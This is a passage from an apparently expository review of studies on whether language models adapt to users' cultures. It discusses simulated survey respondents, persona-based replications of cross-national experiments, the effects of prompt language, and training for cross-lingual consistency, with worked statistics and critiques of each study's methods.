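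The first prompt was "I am from Egypt", followed by an instruction to choose the option that best matched the model's own view, so it isn't obvious that the models should have scored higher. A model that changes its opinion about God to suit the user is flattering them, and many users wouldn't want that. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is desirable. A low score in the first column therefore doesn't prove that a model would give an Egyptian user bad advice.

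Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in other tasks. Researchers assume that people's answers have some connection with their behaviour. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) gives the example of a man who says men should do their share of the housework and votes for parties that agree. A model, however, may endorse a value in a survey and then write texts that reflect a different one.

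Even perfect knowledge of a population would not settle how a model should respond to one person. Suppose that a woman in Moscow asks how to tell her parents that she is moving in with her boyfriend. The model may have learned that about 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults unacceptable. That is a good reason to ask what her parents are like rather than assume that they will object.

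## Simulated people in a repeated psychology experiment

A model can answer many survey questions by recalling what people say about a nation. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) wanted a task where this would help less, so in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* they had GPT-3.5 take part in a psychology experiment. Participants read a news article and then rated how much they agreed with several statements. A model may have learned that Greeks are gloomy about their economy, but it can't predict from that alone how a Greek reader's opinion will change when the article blames immigrants.

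Kwok and colleagues also chose this experiment because it recorded how unfairly treated each participant felt before reading anything, which gave the model information beyond nationality. They thought reactions to persuasive messages were worth studying because they were concerned that models could learn to tailor such messages to individuals.

### Four versions of a news article

Linda Bos and colleagues ran the human experiment online in early 2017 and published it in 2020. They tested whether populist messages, which set ordinary people against a group that is supposedly to blame, persuade readers and move them to act. Participants in 15 countries read a short news item in which a fictional foundation called FutureNow forecast that purchasing power would fall. A quarter read a neutral version, and the rest read one that blamed politicians, immigrants or both.

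Before reading the article, participants rated three statements about whether people like them get their fair share, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating measures relative deprivation. After reading, they rated five more statements on the same scale. Two of these, that the economy will soon decline and that policy must change to protect purchasing power, make up the persuasion score. The other three make up the mobilisation score, which measures how willing participants were to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition.

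Bos and colleagues expected that blaming either politicians or immigrants would persuade more readers and make them more willing to act. Blaming politicians did persuade readers slightly more than the neutral article did, and it made the quarter of readers who felt most deprived more willing to act. But when the article blamed immigrants, readers agreed with it less and became less willing to act. Bos and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the accusation too blatant, or may have hidden their real opinions.

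### One persona for every participant

Kwok and colleagues created 7,286 personas, one for each participant in the final human sample, or about 486 per country. Each prompt looked like a half-completed questionnaire. It listed the persona's demographic details and deprivation ratings, followed by the version of the article the real participant had read, with a description in place of the photograph. It ended with one of the five statements, and GPT-3.5 supplied a number from 1 to 7. A full run therefore took more than 36,000 prompts.

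To test the effect of the country cue, the researchers ran the simulation twice, both times in English. In the unmasked run, the prompt gave the person's country of residence, and the articles that blamed somebody also named the country. In the masked run, the researchers removed these mentions.

### The regression and the sign of each term

Kwok and colleagues then fitted the same regression to the human ratings and to GPT-3.5's. For persuasion, the full equation is:

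P = P̄ + Cᵢ + λ_D·D + λ_E·E + λ_I·I + λ_EI·E·I + λ_DE·D·E + λ_DI·D·I + λ_DEI·D·E·I

P is a participant's persuasion score and P̄ is the overall average. Cᵢ, the country term, is how far scores in country i lie above or below that average after adjusting for the other terms. D is the participant's relative deprivation. E is 1 if the article blamed politicians (the elite) and 0 if it didn't, and I is 1 if it blamed immigrants and 0 if it didn't. The product terms let the effect of one variable depend on another. For example, λ_EI is the effect of blaming both groups beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

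The equation has 15 country terms and seven others, and mobilisation has an equation of the same form, so there are 44 coefficients in all. Kwok and colleagues estimated them in three steps, first without any products, then with products of two variables, and finally with the product of all three. They took each coefficient from the simplest equation that contains it, so λ_E is the average effect of blaming politicians across articles that did and didn't also blame immigrants.

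They compared the two sets of coefficients by sign agreement, the probability that the human coefficient and the model's coefficient are both positive or both negative. It is a probability because each estimate has a margin of error. If p is the probability that the human coefficient is really positive, and q is the same for the model, then

sign agreement = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

In Austria, for example, the persuasion term for people is +0.141 with a standard error of 0.068. This is about two standard errors above zero, so p is 0.98. GPT-3.5's term is +0.001 with a standard error of 0.032, so q is only 0.51. The sign agreement is 0.98 × 0.51 + 0.02 × 0.49, or about 51%. Both estimates are positive, but the agreement is barely above 50% because GPT-3.5's term is so close to zero that it could easily have been negative.

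### What stating the country changed

| Average sign agreement | Country masked | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| 30 country terms | 51% | 70% |
| 14 framing and deprivation terms | 62% | 64% |

Without the country, GPT-3.5 did no better on the country terms than a coin toss, as one would expect. Stating the country raised agreement by 19 percentage points, to a level significantly above chance. (Prompting in each participant's native language, by contrast, made agreement on these terms worse.)

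The other terms hardly changed. The 64% is significantly above chance, unlike the 62%, but a two-point difference is no evidence that specifying the country helped GPT-3.5 predict the effects of blame or deprivation.

The average of 70% also covers large differences between countries. With persuasion and mobilisation combined, agreement was 100% for Italy and 96% for Sweden, but 34% for Switzerland, 26% for Austria and 18% for Israel. Israel was the only country outside Europe, so the experiment can't show how well the cue would work for Egypt or Japan. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge the European focus and the use of only one model as limitations, and that model is now very old.

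### Right signs and wrong sizes

The table shows some of the persuasion coefficients from the run with the country stated, with standard errors in brackets.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative deprivation (D) | +0.277 (0.009) | +0.004 (0.004) | 79% |
| Blaming politicians (E) | +0.068 (0.028) | +0.570 (0.013) | 99% |
| Blaming immigrants (I) | −0.111 (0.028) | −0.749 (0.013) | 100% |
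| Extra effect of blaming both (E·I) | −0.120 (0.056) | +1.111 (0.023) | 1.6% |
| Greece | +1.111 (0.067) | +0.217 (0.031) | 100% |
| Sweden | −0.778 (0.062) | −0.041 (0.029) | 92% |
| Poland | −0.483 (0.071) | +0.019 (0.033) | 29% |

Relative deprivation scores 79%, although it had almost no effect on GPT-3.5's responses. Moving from the lowest deprivation rating to the highest raises persuasion by about 1.7 points on the seven-point scale among people, but by only 0.02 for GPT-3.5. This is awkward because Kwok and colleagues chose the experiment partly for the information it gives about each person's state of mind.

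The country terms have the same problem in a milder form. The human terms for persuasion range from −0.778 in Sweden to +1.111 in Greece, while GPT-3.5's range only from −0.170 to +0.217. The correlation between the human and simulated persuasion terms, calculated from the published coefficients, is about 0.66 across the 15 countries but only about 0.39 without Greece.

GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake with blame, whose effects it exaggerated about sevenfold or eightfold. Kwok and colleagues find it remarkable that the model reproduced the pattern that had surprised Bos and colleagues, with blaming politicians raising persuasion and blaming immigrants lowering it. The term for blaming both groups casts doubt on this. Assuming the four groups of readers were equal in size, the coefficients imply the following changes in persuasion compared with the neutral article:

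| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blames politicians only | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Blames immigrants only | −0.05 | −1.30 |
| Blames both | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Among people, blaming politicians had an effect only when the article did not also blame immigrants. With GPT-3.5, blaming politicians had no effect by itself but raised persuasion by more than a point when the article also blamed immigrants. The average effect across the two cases is positive for both people and the model, which gives a sign agreement of 99% even though the effects appear in opposite cases.

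The materials may be partly responsible. In the templates in the paper's appendix, the article that blames only immigrants has a headline about the foundation blaming politicians. If GPT-3.5 received this version, the article may have been confusing rather than unpersuasive. But the headline could be a mistake only in the appendix.

### Country averages and reactions

The rise from 51% to 70% also calls for caution for a more basic reason. Kwok and colleagues chose an experiment to study reactions, but the country terms measure how high people in a country score on average, whichever article they read. After years of debt crisis, Greeks in 2017 needed little convincing that the economy would decline, and a model could get the sign of the Greek term right from that fact alone. Since every participant read some version of the forecast, the data can't separate what people already believed from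 what the article added.

The equation has no terms that combine country and blame, such as one for how much more strongly Greeks than Swedes respond to an attack on politicians, so it can't test whether GPT-3.5 understood how reactions differ between countries. The human data would hardly have been precise enough to estimate such terms anyway. The effect of blaming politicians has a standard error of 0.028 in the full sample, but in a single country of average size this would grow to about 0.11, which is larger than the effect itself.

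In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 used a country's name to adjust its average answers in roughly the right direction. This is a form of adaptation, but it's close to what the survey studies had already found, and it doesn't show that the model can predict how people in a given country will respond to something new.

### Climate messages in 62 countries

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examined average answers and reactions separately, with far more data. The human experiment had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Some received one of 11 interventions meant to increase concern about climate change, such as information about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation, and the rest received none. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees participants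 earned by doing a tedious task.

As in Kwok and colleagues' study, each persona matched a real participant, and the prompt included their country, education, possessions and political views. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted the answers. Li and Ji compared them with two simple regressions fitted to human data:

| Average error on a 100-point scale | Language models | Regressions |
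|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effect of an intervention | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting reactions to the interventions were twice as large. The regressions were fitted to data from human participants, so it would be unfair to expect the models to beat them. Still, someone who checked only the individual answers would greatly overestimate how well the models predict reactions.

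When the prompt included the real answers of six similar people from the same country, the models predicted individual answers slightly more accurately, but their errors about the effects grew in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on the tree-planting task, this error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. It reduced the error about the effects in eight of the nine cases but didn't consistently improve the predictions of individual answers.

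The countries where a model matched people's answers well were mostly not the ones where it matched the interventions' effects well. Only three of GPT-4o-mini's ten best countries for answers were also among its ten best for effects, and across all countries, the two kinds of error correlated at only 0.10. Some of this mismatch must come from noise in the human data, since each intervention reached only about 80 people per country. But the pattern fits Kwok and colleagues' results, in which the country cue made the simulated national averages more accurate but barely improved the simulated effects of the article.

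Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages to argue against climate action. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on tree planting changed in no consistent direction. Real participants' beliefs correlated only weakly with how many trees they earned (0.11), while the correlation in GPT-4o-mini's simulation was 0.39. The simulation seems to have greatly overstated how much people act on their beliefs.

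### Whether newer models do better

Li and Ji used small models that are now well behind the best. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) applied the same person-by-person method to an experiment in which 522 people judged the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results, including the small size of the label's effect. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, greatly exaggerated the effect. The label explained 17% of the variance that other factors left unexplained in Llama's ratings, compared with about 0.3% in the human ratings. Errors in effect size like GPT-3.5's therefore aren't inevitable, though this experiment didn't compare countries.

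Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, repeated a cross-national experiment with people simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the human study, 3,361 people in 11 countries who believed in climate change learned how much consensus there was about it in their own country. This increased their intention to discuss the subject by 0.031 standard deviations. For the simulated people, the increase was 0.040, well within the margin of 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance.

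The human effect was so close to zero that a program that always predicted no effect would also have passed the test. Shao and colleagues recommend checking for this before running any simulation, by adding 1.645 times the standard error of the human effect to its size. Here that gives 0.031 + 1.645 × 0.030 = 0.080. Since this is below 0.10, passing the test can't show that the model responded to the message at all. Sign agreement doesn't have this weakness, because a model that never reacts would score about 50%.

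Before running the simulation, Shao and colleagues had also planned a second test, which such a program would fail. The test was whether the people who had underestimated the consensus most would revise their estimates most after learning the true figure. Sonnet's simulated people did so, and the strength of the relationship was close to that in the human data (−0.096, compared with −0.081). In an American experiment on a similar message, the strength was again close, at −0.162 for Sonnet and −0.182 for real people. The message moved the simulated Americans' beliefs in the right direction, but by an average of only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people.

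Errors in size matter less if they are consistent, because researchers can correct them. *Large language models can predict results* (2026) found that GPT-4's predicted effects in a collection of 70 American survey experiments correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. Shao and colleagues rescaled these predictions with a factor learned from the other experiments in the collection. The original predictions had 10% less squared error than always guessing zero, and the rescaled ones had 66% less. No single factor could correct GPT-3.5's results in the populism experiment, however, because the model made the effects of blame far too large and those of deprivation far too small.

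### Remembered experiments and small national samples

Using an experiment makes it harder for a model to rely on national stereotypes, but the model may remember the experiment itself. Sonnet recognised the American climate study in all 20 attempts, although it couldn't reproduce the study's consensus figure. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an unpublished experiment from 2010, in which Koreans responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles. Most of the ten models predicted quite well which brand people would choose under each promotion, but none predicted the spread of quantities as well as a baseline that gave the same overall human distribution for every promotion. Since all the participants were Korean, the experiment can't show whether the models would have predicted a different response elsewhere.

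The Moral Machine experiment has much more data on differences between countries. People in 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom to spare in a crash, and their preferences varied by country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that a paragraph about a country's values barely moved a model away from its default choices. Earlier work cited in the paper found the opposite problem with personas, which shift models' moral decisions substantially more than the same traits shift real people's. But these studies again compare what people in each country choose, rather than how a message changes their minds.

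A test of national differences in reactions needs large samples in every country. Shao and colleagues calculate that a human experiment needs about 540 people in each group before even a perfect simulation can be shown to match its effect to within 0.10 standard deviations, or about 136 for a margin of 0.20. Bos and colleagues had around 120 readers per version in each country, and the climate experiment had about 80 people per intervention. Researchers would have to recruit many more people in each country before they could test whether a model can predict that Greeks and Swedes will react differently to the same article.

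## Whether prompting in the local language helps

Most of the prompts described so far were in English, and the cultural cue was a country name, a norm or a persona. Many users give no such cue, but a model could take the language they write in as evidence of their culture. Researchers test whether models do this by cross-lingual probing, in which they ask a model the same question in several languages and see whether its answers move toward the culture of each language's speakers.

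AlKhamissi and colleagues explain why prompting in the local language might help. A culture produces most of its writing in one dominant language, so a model learns much of what it knows about Egypt from Arabic text. A prompt in Arabic should then activate the part of the network that holds this knowledge. They treat both steps as approximations, since people write French in Senegal as well as in France, and some Egyptians post their opinions in English.

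*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) uses language as a proxy for culture on similar grounds. Cultural commonsense means the beliefs and norms that members of a culture share and expect each other to know. The researchers found that models understood some cultures much better than others, and that performance also varied with the language of the prompt. Commonsense is a hard case for the theory because people in any language seldom write down what everyone around them already knows.

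Prompting in the local language can fail to elicit local knowledge. Japanese speakers who are asked in English what colour a pumpkin is often answer "green", because most pumpkins in Japan are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese, but "green" when asked specifically about pumpkins in Japan.

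### Early results with surveys and simulated readers

Durmus and colleagues put their survey questions to an early Anthropic model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country. Its answers did not move toward those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. Even in Russian, they were closest to the answers of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries. The researchers suggest the cause is the model's training, which relied mostly on English text and on ratings from North Americans. Poor translation probably isn't the reason, because native speakers on the team checked the model's own translations of the questions. They tested only one model, in 2023.

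Other models of that period did change their answers with the prompt language. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the values a model expressed were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between Chinese and English. This difference doesn't show that the Chinese answers were closer to the views of people in China.

Kwok and colleagues could check the direction of the change because they had real participants' answers from the populism experiment. Their prompts always stated the participant's country. They first ran the simulation in each of 12 languages, using one language per run. In the Greek run, for example, every simulated participant read the article in Greek, whatever their country. Sign agreement on the country terms stayed high in every language. On the terms for blame and deprivation, it was no longer significantly above chance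 in Greek and Hebrew, the only two of the 12 languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

They then mixed the languages within a run in three ways:

- Every participant got the main language of their own country.
- Every country got one language, but the researchers assigned the languages to countries at random, so that all the Greeks might read Dutch.
- Every participant got a random language, regardless of country.

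When each individual was assigned a random prompt language, GPT-3.5 still agreed with people on the country terms more often than chance. When each country was assigned a single language, GPT-3.5 no longer agreed more often than chance, whether that language was native or randomly assigned.

Suppose that prompting in Greek raises GPT-3.5's ratings by 0.2 points, whoever the simulated participant is. If every participant is prompted in Greek, ratings rise equally for all countries, and the country terms stay the same because they measure distance from the overall average. If each participant is assigned a random language, every country gets roughly the same mix, so the country terms change little. But if only the Greek participants are prompted in Greek, the whole 0.2 is added to the Greek country term. In the English run, GPT-3.5's country terms for persuasion were so close to zero that a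 shift of this size could reverse the sign of almost any of them.

The contrast shows that the effect of language is systematic, because random errors in individual answers would have lowered agreement just as much when the languages varied from person to person. The shift is also in the wrong direction. Kwok and colleagues write that "prompting language makes a difference, but not the correct difference". If Greek prompts had made the answers more like those of Greeks, agreement should have risen when each country got its own language. Instead it fell, as it did when countries got each other's languages.

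The prompt already named the country, so the experiment shows only that using the native language as well didn't help. The language might still have helped GPT-3.5 if it had been the only cue.

### Arabic and English prompts for Egyptians and Americans

AlKhamissi and colleagues found some support for the expectation when they simulated matched survey respondents from Egypt and the United States. The table gives the soft scores, where 100 is a perfect match with the real respondents.

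| | Egyptians, in English | Egyptians, in Arabic | Americans, in English | Americans, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama-2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Prompting in Arabic raised GPT-3.5's match with Egyptians by 3.1 points and lowered its match with Americans by 2.2, as one would expect if a language carries its speakers' culture. AceGPT showed the same pattern, but Llama-2 got worse at playing Egyptians when prompted in Arabic. AceGPT is Llama-2 with further training on Arabic and English text, so the comparison suggests that prompting in Arabic helps only if a model has learned enough from Arabic text.

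Prompting the multilingual model mT0-XXL in Arabic raised its score for Egyptians by 1.5 points, but it raised its score for Americans by 4.6. Arabic apparently made this model better at the task in general, so the Egyptian score alone isn't enough to judge whether the local language helps with cultural adaptation. On the hard metric, which counts only exact matches, the score for Egyptians fell.

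The gains are small compared with the difference between the countries. Even when prompted in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched Americans almost 14 points better than it matched Egyptians. Its improvement with Egyptians came from only three of the survey's seven themes (social values, political interest and security). AlKhamissi and colleagues used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians don't speak in daily life. They think Egyptian dialect would work better with a model trained on enough of it, but they didn't test this.

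### Questions with a factual answer

Later researchers found larger benefits when they asked about facts instead of opinions. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, separated the language of a question from the culture it is about. For example, they asked in both English and Chinese at what age children start preschool in China and in the United States. Their 9,500 questions cover seven languages and are taken or translated from BLEnD, a collection of short questions about everyday life in different countries.

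Ying and colleagues tested eight models, which on average scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English. On questions about Indonesia, they scored 15.7 points higher in the local language. On questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no training in Persian.

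Prompting in the local language did not make models score higher on the local culture than on the United States. When the questions were in Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on the United States than on Spain. Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on questions about Spain.

Ying and colleagues also looked at which neurons were most active in two small models. Some neurons were highly active when a model answered a question in Chinese but not when it answered the same question in English. Where the local language improved the answers, the share of such neurons was usually larger for questions about the local culture than for questions about America. This fits the idea that models store some knowledge together with the language they learned it in. However, Spanish didn't follow the pattern, and the analysis doesn't show that these neurons hold the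 facts that were missing in English.

Part of the benefit may come from how answers are marked. The English version of the test uses translations of accepted answers that were originally in the local language. A model that names an Indonesian snack in English could lose credit because the translated list gives the name in a different form.

### Knowing the culture and knowing the language

A model may recall more about Iran in Persian but also understand Persian less well than English, so comparing its scores in the two languages mixes these effects. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with about 80 models and 13 languages. Models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. One set requires no local knowledge, so it measures how well a model handles the language. The other requires knowledge of a particular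 place and comes mostly from regional exams.

The two sets may not be equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on the same scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They estimated each model's ability separately for each set and each language, then calculated

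knowledge gap = (local − English ability on local questions) − (local − English ability on general questions)

The table gives averages for four groups of languages, ordered from least to most available text. A negative number means models did better in English.

| | General questions | Local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
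| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

On this scale, a difference of −1.22 lowers a 50% chance of a correct answer to 23%. Switching from English to Telugu or Nepali therefore reduces accuracy sharply on general questions, but much less on questions about the region. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language gives models better access to local knowledge, but that their weak skills in the language hide this advantage. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that they report in detail.

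Whether prompting in the local language helps depends on the language and the model. For a typical model and a question about Nepal, English gives the better answer. The local language helped most clearly for Chinese and French, with advantages of 0.48 and 0.42 over English. The four proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, handle languages other than English better than the other models do, and they gave better answers in the local language in most cases.

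The way Zhang and colleagues infer better access to knowledge has a problem. The general questions come from a translated English test, whereas the local questions were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Each set may therefore be easier in its original language, either because translation loses something or because the models saw the original questions in training. Either effect would produce a positive knowledge gap even if the prompt language didn't affect what a model could recall. Native speakers checked the English translations, which helps with translation loss but not with exposure in training.

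### When the language is the only cue

Ying and colleagues named the country in their questions, and Zhang and colleagues named it in their local questions, so the models never had to infer a culture from the language. Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether models could infer it. In one task, a model has to choose which name is more common "here", an American one or a local one, such as George or Sergey. They compared a prompt in the local language that named no country with an English prompt that began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia". They tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali.

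Models usually chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often when an English prompt stated the country than when the prompt's language was the only clue. The difference reached 68 points for Aya-8B, a model designed to be multilingual, in Bengali. It was smaller for larger models of the same family. For questions about Russia, Gemma-2-9B chose the local answer 55% of the time with only the language as a clue and 86% of the time when the prompt stated the country. For Turkey, the figures were 56% and 91%. Guessing would give 50%, so the language helped this model very little.

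The gap shrank dramatically when Veselovsky and colleagues put the name of a local dish, currency, city or object before the question. They also traced how Gemma-2-9B processed the prompts by copying its internal state from one prompt into another. The prompt's language and the stated country took effect in the same layers, but language had less effect, so it seems to act as a weaker form of the same cue.

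When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining may be reasonable, because the language of a prompt is an ambiguous cue and in some cases the best response is to ask. The model can't get credit for declining on a test that allows only two answers.

When the prompt stated the country, each of the five models tested wrote stories that were more alike for the same prompt, and an LLM judge rated them more stereotypical. The increase in similarity was small, from 0.333 to 0.359 for Gemma-2-27B on a measure where identical texts would score 1. A user who writes in Turkish without mentioning Turkey may therefore get a story that is less Turkish but also slightly less predictable.

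### Advice in 12 languages

Researchers who want to know how a model would respond to Koreans often write in English and tell the model to answer as a native Korean speaker. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether this gives the same result as asking in Korean. They took 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues, and translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered in each language. The researchers translated these answers into English and compared them with the answers the models gave in English when told to respond as native speakers of each language.

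In one example, a user's boyfriend responds to every complaint by saying that he didn't mean to. When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, not to attack him. When it answered in English in the role of a native Korean speaker, it suggested a sterner reply demanding that he take responsibility.

Across all languages, the persona answers contained more friendly and positive words, but they were less concrete, addressed the other person's feelings less, and gave users less help with planning what to say and anticipating the reaction. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English, 32.3% with the persona and 28.8% in the local language. The persona therefore reduced confrontation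 by only about a third as much as the local language did.

Translation errors could have caused some of this, so Won and Hu repeated the analysis using only the questions that still closely matched the original after translation into the other language and back. In most languages, models had chosen confrontation more often with the persona than when prompted in the local language, and the direction of the difference stayed the same in all 12 languages. However, this check might miss subtle changes in politeness, which matter a lot in scenarios such as a quarrel with a boyfriend.

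Won and Hu acknowledge that neither kind of answer can count as more Korean, because they did not ask any Koreans what they would advise. Their study shows that an English persona can't substitute for a test in the local language, but not which of the two serves users better. For values, Won and Hu cite a 2025 study by Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn as evidence that prompting in the local language or with explicit cultural framing brings models only slightly closer to people's answers.

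### Why the studies disagree

Training data explains some of the differences. The evidence includes the contrast between Llama-2 and AceGPT and comparisons of models built in different countries. On local questions, Zhang and colleagues found that models from China had an advantage of 1.07 in Chinese over English, compared with only 0.28 for other models. For Arabic, models from the United Arab Emirates had an advantage of 0.82, while the others did slightly better in English. The general amount of multilingual training seems to matter less for values. Rystrøm and colleagues, cited by Bagheri Nezhad, found that a model's multilingual ability does not reliably predict how well it matches a culture.

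Even an accurate translation can distort the results. Bagheri Nezhad describes how translated tests can keep the assumptions of their English originals, including what counts as common knowledge. A dilemma from an English-language forum may read well in Korean but still be one that a Korean wouldn't have, or wouldn't describe that way. A model may also give different answers on a rating scale for the same opinion if "strongly agree" sounds more emphatic in one language than in another. This could produce the kind of shift that Kwok and colleagues found, but they didn't test for it.

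The effect of the local language also depends on whether the prompt states a country. If it does, the model doesn't need the language to identify the culture, so the language can only affect how well the model understands the question and what it recalls. Prompting in the local language helped in the factual tests, at least in languages that the models knew well. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, there was no fact to recall, and the language only added a separate shift in the responses. If the prompt doesn't state a country, the model has to infer the culture from the language, and the results of Durmus and colleagues and Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that models often fail to do this.

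The researchers differed most in what they counted as success. The age at which Chinese children start preschool has a correct answer, which many Chinese texts presumably state. No such text states what share of Chinese people would put the economy before democracy. People who write online are not a representative sample of a country, so a model that learned the opinions in all Chinese text could still be wrong about the average person in China. A prompt language that improves factual answers therefore won't necessarily improve survey answers. *Location Not Found* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its test, LocQA, measures whether models adapt facts to an unstated location, and the paper treats alignment with cultural values as a separate ability that the test doesn't cover.

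### Whether answers should change with the language

So far, success has meant that the answers move toward the culture of the language's speakers. That shift would be wrong for some users. A British user who is learning Spanish and asks a question in Spanish about literature may not want an answer meant for somebody in Spain.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, distinguish two things a model should do for a user whose background it knows. It should give that user the same answer in every language (cross-lingual consistency), and the answer should fit the user's stated background (persona adherence). A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is perfectly consistent but ignores the persona. If it gives the Mexican answer only in Spanish, it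 follows the persona in that language but is inconsistent.

They tested three open models with 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages, after removing any mention of a country. They measured consistency with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters. Here the languages are the raters:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

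If a model gives the same answer in two languages 70% of the time, and chance alone would produce 25% agreement, κ is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. Each invalid response counts as different from every other response, so a model that produces nonsense in every language doesn't appear consistent.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ without a persona | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| κ with a persona | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
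| κ with a persona, after training | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Adherence before training | 42.4% | 49.9% | 58.4% |
| Adherence after training | 43.2% | 43.1% | 55.9% |

Stating the user's nationality barely made the answers more consistent, so the language still influenced them even when the model had a much better cue. Resck and colleagues examined what answer Llama would have given at each layer. In the later layers, its answers increasingly matched the country that people typically associate with the language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian. A cue can be strong enough to make answers inconsistent but too weak to produce the local answer reliably, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of language in the study by Veselovsky and colleagues.

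To improve consistency, the researchers had each model answer questions in all eight languages without a persona. They then trained the model to prefer its most common answer to each question in every language. This raised κ by 0.04 to 0.09 when the prompt included a persona, and by 0.07 to 0.10 when it didn't. Adherence did not improve, and in Llama it fell by almost 7 points. This is unsurprising, because the most common answer across languages has no particular connection with what a Mexican user would say. Llama also lost 5 to 8 points on a test of cultural knowledge. A modified version of the training avoided most of these losses.

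Resck and colleagues argue for consistent answers across languages only when the model knows who the user is. When the model has no persona for the user, they think it is often appropriate for answers to change with the language. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, give the example of asking whether to tip after a restaurant meal. The usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese. They wanted to know whether training a model to be consistent on ordinary facts would remove such differences.

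Researchers trained three small models on questions that have the same answer everywhere. The most reliable method taught a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. They then tested the models on GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about regional facts and customs, and accuracy did not systematically decline. For one model, they also measured accuracy on only the questions whose correct answers differ between languages. The largest drop was 1.5 percentage points, in Chinese, from 56%.

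On BLEnD, the models wrote their own answers and had to infer the place from the language. Accuracy was again mostly stable, but it fell more often in other languages than in English. Gemma3-4B had the largest drop, at 4.3 points.

These results offer limited reassurance, because the training hardly made the models more consistent on cultural questions. With the most reliable method, consistency rose by 6 to 16 points on the kinds of questions used in training, but by no more than 4 points on GeoMLAMA. Qi and colleagues suggest that models represent the two kinds of questions differently, so training on one has little effect on the other. If so, the cultural answers survived because the models were trained on other kinds of questions. A method that made models consistent on all kinds of questions might do more harm to cultural answers.

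A model that writes its own answer to a question like the one about tipping can be both consistent and adaptive. It can say in any language that diners are expected to tip in the United States but not in Japan, an answer that multiple-choice tests don't allow. This would be consistent across languages, and it would also help an American in Tokyo who asks in English, for whom the usual English answer is wrong.

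## Training models to adapt

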